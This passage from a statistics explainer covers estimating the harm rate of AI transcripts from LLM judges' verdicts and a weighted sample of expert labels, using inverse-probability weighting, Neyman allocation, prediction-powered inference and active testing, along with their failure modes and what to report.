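For the harm rate, that would mean counting all 250 disputed transcripts first as harmless and then as harmful. The evaluator would report a range of 1.5% to 4%, which is more honest than a single figure from the agreements. The true rate could still fall outside this range if some of the agreed verdicts are wrong.

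Removing cases for other reasons can also bias a result. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) examines filters that delete test questions a model may have seen in training. These filters also delete some questions the model hasn't seen, and the paper warns that the remaining questions may no longer represent the original test.

A judge's accuracy on the whole pool is an average of its accuracy on the two sets, weighted by their size. For A:

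0.025 × 68% + 0.975 × 99.3% = 98.5%

The expert's 250 labels provide the 68%, and a random sample of the agreements can provide an estimate of the 99.3%.

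## Estimating a harm rate from disagreements and a sample of agreements

An evaluator can estimate the harm rate of the whole pool by having the expert label the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements. The sample is needed because errors the models share appear only among the agreements. The evaluator then has to weight each label by the number of transcripts it represents, because disagreements are much more common among the labelled transcripts than in the pool.

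### Weighting each label

If the expert labels one in 16 of the transcripts that neither judge flags, each of those labels counts 16 times. If the expert labels every disagreement, each of those labels counts once. This is *inverse-probability weighting*: the weight of a label is 1 divided by the chance that its transcript had of being selected. Write *yᵢ* = 1 if transcript *i* is harmful and 0 if it is not, *πᵢ* for its chance of selection and *N* for the size of the pool. Then, adding up over the labelled transcripts:

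estimated harm rate = (1/*N*) × Σ *yᵢ*/*πᵢ*

Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, after a 1952 paper. It is unbiased, which means that its average over all the samples the evaluator might have drawn equals the true rate. A harmful transcript enters the sum with probability *πᵢ* and adds 1/*πᵢ* when it does, so its average contribution is:

*πᵢ* × 1/*πᵢ* = 1

Each harmful transcript adds 1 on average, whatever its chance of selection, and harmless ones add nothing, so the sum equals, on average, the number of harmful transcripts in the pool. This result does not depend on the judges' accuracy or on whether their errors are independent.

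The argument requires every transcript to have some chance of selection. A transcript that the expert could never have seen adds 0 to the estimate, and no weighting of the others can correct for that. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021) show in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* that the resulting error equals the contribution of the excluded cases. In the example of 10,000 transcripts, an evaluator who labelled only the disagreements would find 40 harmful transcripts and estimate a harm rate of 0.4%. Also labelling the 150 transcripts that both judges flag would raise the estimate to 1.6%. This would still miss the 40 harmful transcripts that neither judge flags, which account for another 0.4 percentage points.

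The evaluator also has to know each transcript's chance of selection. Suppose the expert picks 600 of the unflagged transcripts by skimming for suspicious ones, which makes harmful transcripts twice as likely to be chosen. The 600 would then contain about five harmful transcripts instead of two or three. If each transcript still counted 16 times, the estimated harm rate would be 2.4%.

### A design with 1,000 labels

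Suppose the evaluator can get 1,000 expert labels. The expert labels all 400 transcripts that at least one judge flags and a random 600 of the 9,600 that neither flags.

| Verdicts | Transcripts | Labelled | Weight | Harmful among labelled | Estimated harmful in pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both judges flag | 150 | 150 | 1 | 120 | 120 |
| Only A flags | 100 | 100 | 1 | 30 | 30 |
| Only B flags | 150 | 150 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
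| Neither flags | 9,600 | 600 | 16 | 2.5 on average | 40 on average |
| Whole pool | 10,000 | 1,000 | | 162.5 on average | 200 on average |

The average estimate is 200 in 10,000, the true harm rate of 2%. Without the weights, the evaluator would report about 16%.

A real sample contains a whole number of harmful transcripts. If the expert finds two among the 600, the estimate is 160 + 32 = 192, or 1.92%. If the expert finds three, it is 2.08%. The *standard error* measures how far such estimates typically fall from the true rate. All of it comes from the 600, because the expert labels every transcript in the other groups:

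standard error = 16 × √(600 × 1/240 × 239/240 × 15/16) ÷ 10,000 = 0.24 percentage points

Here 1/240 is the share of unflagged transcripts that are harmful, and 15/16 is the share of unflagged transcripts that the expert doesn't read. With 1,000 labels drawn at random from the whole pool, the standard error would be 0.42 percentage points. A random sample would need about 2,500 labels to match the design's standard error.

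The same labels give estimates of each judge's error rate and recall. A makes 80 errors in the disagreement set and 30 false alarms that B shares. If the expert finds two harmful transcripts among the 600, the estimate adds 32 shared misses. A's estimated error rate is then 1.42%, compared with a true 1.5%, and its estimated recall is 150 ÷ 192, or 78%, compared with a true 75%. A's lead over B in accuracy is still exactly 0.9 points.

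### When the sample contains few harmful transcripts, or none

The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. With two harmful transcripts among the 600, it runs from 1.49% to 2.35%. The lower end is impossible, because the expert has already found 160 harmful transcripts, or 1.6% of the pool. The formula assumes that errors follow a bell curve, which is a poor approximation when the count is as small as two.

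An exact calculation is better. Two harmful transcripts in a sample of 600 are compatible with 5 to 112 in the group of 9,600, so the harm rate could be between 1.65% and 2.7%, and A's recall could be between 55% and 91%. The shared misses are a tiny fraction of the pool, but they account for almost all the remaining uncertainty about recall.

About one time in 13, the 600 would contain no harmful transcripts at all. The estimate would then be 1.6%, and the formula would give a standard error of zero. To avoid this false certainty, the evaluator can ask how common harm could be without making a clean sample surprising. If a share *p* of the unflagged transcripts is harmful, the chance of finding none in 600 is about (1 − *p*)⁶⁰⁰. This equals 5% when *p* is 0.5%:

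(1 − 0.005)⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

With 95% confidence, at most about 0.5% of the 9,600 transcripts, or 48, are harmful. The overall harm rate is therefore at most 2.08%, and A's recall is at least 72%. After *n* clean labels, the upper limit is approximately 3 ÷ *n*, so the evaluator would need about 3,000 clean labels to lower the limit to 0.1%.

### Dividing the labels between groups

*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) proves that an estimate of this kind is unbiased for any division of the pool into groups, provided that each group gets at least one randomly chosen label. The division affects only the precision. The most precise choice, known as Neyman allocation, gives each group a number of labels in proportion to:

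size of the group × √(*p*(1 − *p*))

where *p* is the share of the group that is harmful. A group deserves more labels if it is large or if its labels are hard to predict. In the example, the 9,600 unflagged transcripts would get 812 of the 1,000 labels even though only one in 240 is harmful. The transcripts that both judges flag would get 79, those that only A flags 60, and those that only B flags 49.

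The standard error would then be 0.22 points instead of 0.24, a small gain, and the evaluator would lose the exact comparison between A and B, which requires labels for every disagreement. Labelling all 250 disagreements makes sense for an evaluator who wants both results, but one who cares only about the harm rate should label fewer of them and more agreements.

Neyman allocation also depends on harm rates that the evaluator doesn't know yet. A small first batch can provide estimates, but 100 unflagged transcripts would probably include no harmful ones, and the formula would then assign that group no more labels. Assuming a minimum harm rate, such as 0.5%, is safer for any group where the judges could share errors.

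If the judges give scores as well as verdicts, the evaluator can split the large group further. Suppose the 1,000 unflagged transcripts with the highest scores contain 30 of the 40 shared misses. Giving 221 of the 600 labels to those transcripts and 379 to the other 8,600 would lower the standard error to 0.18 points. *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (2026) proposes a similar grouping for studies in which a language model labels most of the documents and people label a sample. Scores don't help with harmful transcripts that both judges confidently pass, such as those written in a code the judges can't read, so only the labels in the low-scoring group can reveal them.

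### Using a judge's verdicts as predictions

*Prediction-powered inference*, or PPI, uses a judge's verdicts on the whole pool and a random sample of labels to correct them. With each verdict and label written as 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless:

estimate = judge's flag rate on the pool + average of (label − verdict) in the sample

Judge A flags 2.5% of the pool. In a random sample of 1,000 transcripts, A would miss about five harmful ones and wrongly flag about ten harmless ones, so the correction would average (5 − 10) ÷ 1,000 = −0.5 percentage points, giving an estimate of 2.5% − 0.5% = 2%. The estimate is unbiased even if the judge is inaccurate, because the sample measures the judge's errors, including any that other judges share. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) points out that survey statisticians already knew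 this method as the difference estimator.

A poor judge can still make the estimate less precise. A weight *λ* on the verdicts reduces this risk:

estimate = *λ* × flag rate on the pool + average of (label − *λ* × verdict) in the sample

Setting *λ* to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives the original formula. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed *λ* and that a good choice makes it at least as precise as using the labels alone. In the running example, the best *λ* for A is about 0.6, close to the share of its flags that are correct. With 1,000 random labels, the standard error is 0.42 points without the judge, 0.37 with *λ* = 1 and 0.31 with *λ* = 0.6.

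Kawano and colleagues show why the weight matters. They estimated the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-4 model on 34 types of task, using labels for 10% of the questions, about 27 per type. The typical error was 8.2 percentage points with these labels alone. Using an older mathematics model's results to predict Phi-4's raised the error to 10.6 points, but adjusting the weight reduced it to 8.0. The share of earlier models that had answered each question correctly was a better predictor, and the error was 7.4 points with or without the adjustment.

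### Letting a model set the chances of selection

PPI chooses the labelled cases uniformly at random. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, combine its correction with unequal chances of selection. For a judge's verdict *fᵢ* on each transcript:

estimate = average over the pool of [*fᵢ* + (*yᵢ* − *fᵢ*)/*πᵢ* if the expert labels transcript *i*, and *fᵢ* if not]

If every *πᵢ* is the same, this is PPI. Zrnic and Candès prove that the estimate is most precise when *πᵢ* is proportional to the expected size of the model's error. For yes/no verdicts, that is the square root of the chance that the verdict is wrong. A transcript with a 16% chance of a wrong verdict should therefore be four times as likely to be sent to the expert as one with a 1% chance. Disagreement between judges is one way to estimate these chances.

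The estimates of error can be wrong. If a model is confident but wrong about a transcript, the transcript's chance of selection may be close to zero, and its weight will be very large if the expert labels it. Zrnic and Candès therefore mix their selection chances with uniform ones. Suppose the evaluator can label 1,000 of the 10,000 transcripts and mixes the two equally. Every transcript then has at least a 5% chance of selection, so no label has a weight above 20.

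Researchers tested the method on a survey taken after the 2020 US election, using it to estimate public approval of each candidate's messaging. It needed over 85% fewer answers than ordinary random sampling for Joe Biden and over 70% fewer for Donald Trump. It needed about 25% fewer than PPI, so most of the reduction came simply from using predictions. The intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. But when the researchers trained the predictive model on only ten examples, choosing cases by its uncertainty could be worse than choosing them at random. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) also describes poorly estimated uncertainty as a challenge for the method.

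*Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method for measuring a model's error by choosing cases to label one at a time. A second model, the surrogate, predicts how likely the tested model is to be wrong on each remaining case, and each case's chance of being chosen next is proportional to that prediction. The evaluator can retrain the surrogate as labels arrive.

Simple inverse weights no longer work here, because each selection removes a case from the pool and changes the chances of the others. Farquhar and colleagues derived a correction. If the evaluator will label *M* of *N* cases, and the case selected at step *m* had a chance *q* of being chosen at that step, its weight is:

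weight = 1 + ((*N* − *M*)/(*N* − *m*)) × (1/((*N* − *m* + 1)*q*) − 1)

The estimated error rate is the average of the *M* weighted errors. Under uniform selection, every weight is 1. With 1,000 labels from a pool of 10,000, the first case selected gets a weight of 0.19 if it was ten times as likely as average to be selected, and 1.9 if it was half as likely. Farquhar and colleagues found that the same correction can be useless or even harmful when training neural networks, because the bias sometimes helps a network generalize, but that benefit doesn't apply to estimating an error rate.

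The surrogate is most useful if it can disagree with the tested model. Kossen and colleagues tried choosing cases by an image classifier's own uncertainty. For one network, this was worse than random selection because the network was confident about many of its mistakes. A random forest, a much simpler kind of model, was the best surrogate for that network because it made different mistakes. In larger tests with groups of networks as surrogates, active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random selection for two image sets and about half as many for a harder one.

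| Method | How the evaluator chooses cases | What represents the unlabelled cases |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling by group | At random within each group | Labelled cases from the same group |
| PPI | At random from the whole pool | A model's predictions, corrected by the labels |
| Active statistical inference | More often where the model is likely to be wrong | A model's predictions, corrected by the labels |
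| Active testing | One at a time, more often where the tested model is likely to be wrong | Weighted labelled cases |

### Results for language models and safety

*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) shows how to reduce the computation needed for active testing of language models. The surrogate model learns from examples in its prompt, needs no updating as labels arrive, and can be smaller than the model it helps to test.

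Past results can also guide the choice of what to sample. Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, used the records of about 2,200 older models to decide which questions to ask each of 2,200 newer ones. On MMLU-Pro, 1,500 chosen questions gave the same precision as about 7,500 random ones. The 95% intervals contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time, and this rate didn't vary systematically with a model's age or accuracy. Without past results for the benchmark, the gain over random sampling was at most 32%. The method is designed to reduce the number of questions put to the model, but the same calculation applies if the main aim is to save an expert's time.

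The largest safety application is at Pinterest, an image-sharing service. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's system, which has estimated the share of views going to content that violates its policies every day for over a year. A post's chance of selection depends on its views and on a risk score from the company's safety models, with a minimum above zero. An LLM labels the selected posts, and people check some of its labels. In three policy areas, sampling with the risk scores raised the share of violating posts in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11 for the same number of labels.

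Dobi and colleagues also simulated what happens when the risk score gets much worse at recognising violations. The estimates stayed unbiased, but the intervals became 63% wider. A bad judge used in this role therefore makes the estimate less precise without biasing it.

Smaller studies show how much the weights can change a result. *Lumen-bench* (2026), a safety test of models that can use software tools, had a person label 83 Portuguese responses drawn from across a judge's four categories. The person labelled 40 of them (48%) harmful. Weighting each category by its frequency among all 16,822 responses raised the estimate to 82.5%, compared with the judge's 94.8%. The interval ran from 69% to 93%, assuming that the single labeller was right and that the judge errs in the same way under all the test's conditions.

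*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) examined security flaws in add-ons for AI agents. The researchers over-sampled add-ons containing scripts, which made up 40% of the sample but only 11.5% of the full collection. Weighting the results to correct for this lowered the estimated share of add-ons with flaws from 38.7% to 27.3%.

### How the estimate can go wrong

Even a slight preference for certain cases can distort the result if the evaluator doesn't know about it. Kawano and colleagues demonstrated this with PRISM, a set of 68,371 chatbot responses that users had rated from 1 to 100. They imitated a review process that favours bad experiences by selecting preferred responses at 0.54 times the rate of rejected ones. The correlation between a response's rating and its selection was only about 0.03.

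Treating the labelled responses as a random sample biased the estimates, and the 95% intervals contained the true average far less than 95% of the time. Adding more labels narrowed the intervals without reducing the bias. PPI didn't solve the problem either, because the judge's errors on the labelled responses weren't representative of its errors overall. Users rated their preferred responses about 28 points higher than the others, but the judge's scores differed by only about 5. Many real collections of transcripts have the same weakness, because complaints or automated flags often determine which transcripts a reviewer sees.

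Choosing new cases after seeing some labels creates a similar problem. Suppose the expert finds a harmful transcript about tax fraud among the 600, searches for similar ones and finds four more. Adding these to the sample with a weight of 16 would raise the estimated harm rate by 0.64 points. The evaluator should report them separately, or follow a rule that records every transcript's chance of selection at each step, as Wu and colleagues do. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work on PPI for AI evaluation assumes that earlier results don't affect how cases are selected, although recent extensions allow them to.

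Wrong labels do the most damage when harm is rare. If the expert mistakenly calls 0.5% of harmless transcripts harmful, the estimated harm rate in the example rises from 2% to about 2.5%, mostly because of three false alarms among the 600 that each count 16 times. Dobi and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which 0.1% of posts break the rules and the labeller wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. About half of the apparent violations are then mistakes. If the evaluator knows the labeller's recall and false alarm rate, a standard formula corrects the result:

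true rate = (measured rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false alarm rate)

For the expert in the example, assuming perfect recall, this gives (2.49% − 0.5%) ÷ (100% − 0.5%) = 2%. To estimate these rates, a second expert should recheck some of the labels. These should include the few harmful ones among the 600, because each has a large effect on the estimate, and a random sample of the harmless ones, because rechecking harmful labels alone can only lower the estimate.

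Very large weights make an estimate unstable. If the expert had labelled only 60 of the 9,600 unflagged transcripts, each would count 160 times, and a single harmful one would add 1.6 points to the harm rate. In Dobi and colleagues' simulation, selecting in proportion to the risk score narrowed the intervals by 46%, but selecting in proportion to its fourth power made them 2.9 times as wide as selecting in proportion to the score itself. They monitor this instability with the effective sample size, which for weights *w* is (Σ*w*)² ÷ Σ*w*². It is about 650 for the 1,000-label design, although that design is more precise than 1,000 random labels. The formula measures only how uneven the weights are and does not reflect the benefit of labelling the right cases, so Dobi and colleagues also track how many violations the sample contains.

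The estimate applies only to the pool. If the 10,000 transcripts come from paid testers, or from a month before attackers discovered a new trick, even a perfect estimate of their harm rate may poorly predict the rate users will encounter. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), which simulates partial human audits of AI benchmarks, lists changed inputs and wrong human labels among the factors it doesn't fully model.

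### What to report

Readers can check such an estimate if the evaluator publishes the following information. The example assumes the expert found two harmful transcripts among the 600.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| The pool, including its source, its dates and any exclusions | 10,000 transcripts |
| Each group's chance of selection and how the evaluator drew the sample | 1 for the 400 transcripts that either judge flagged, and 1/16 for the others, drawn by random number |
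| Labels and harmful transcripts in each group | 120 of 150 joint flags, 40 of 250 disagreements, 2 of 600 unflagged |
| The weighted estimate, its interval and the method | 1.92%, with an exact 95% interval of 1.65% to 2.7% |
| The largest effect of a single label | 0.16 percentage points |
| Label quality | How often a second expert reversed harmful labels and harmless ones, given separately |
| Harmful transcripts found outside the sample | Listed separately and left out of the estimate |
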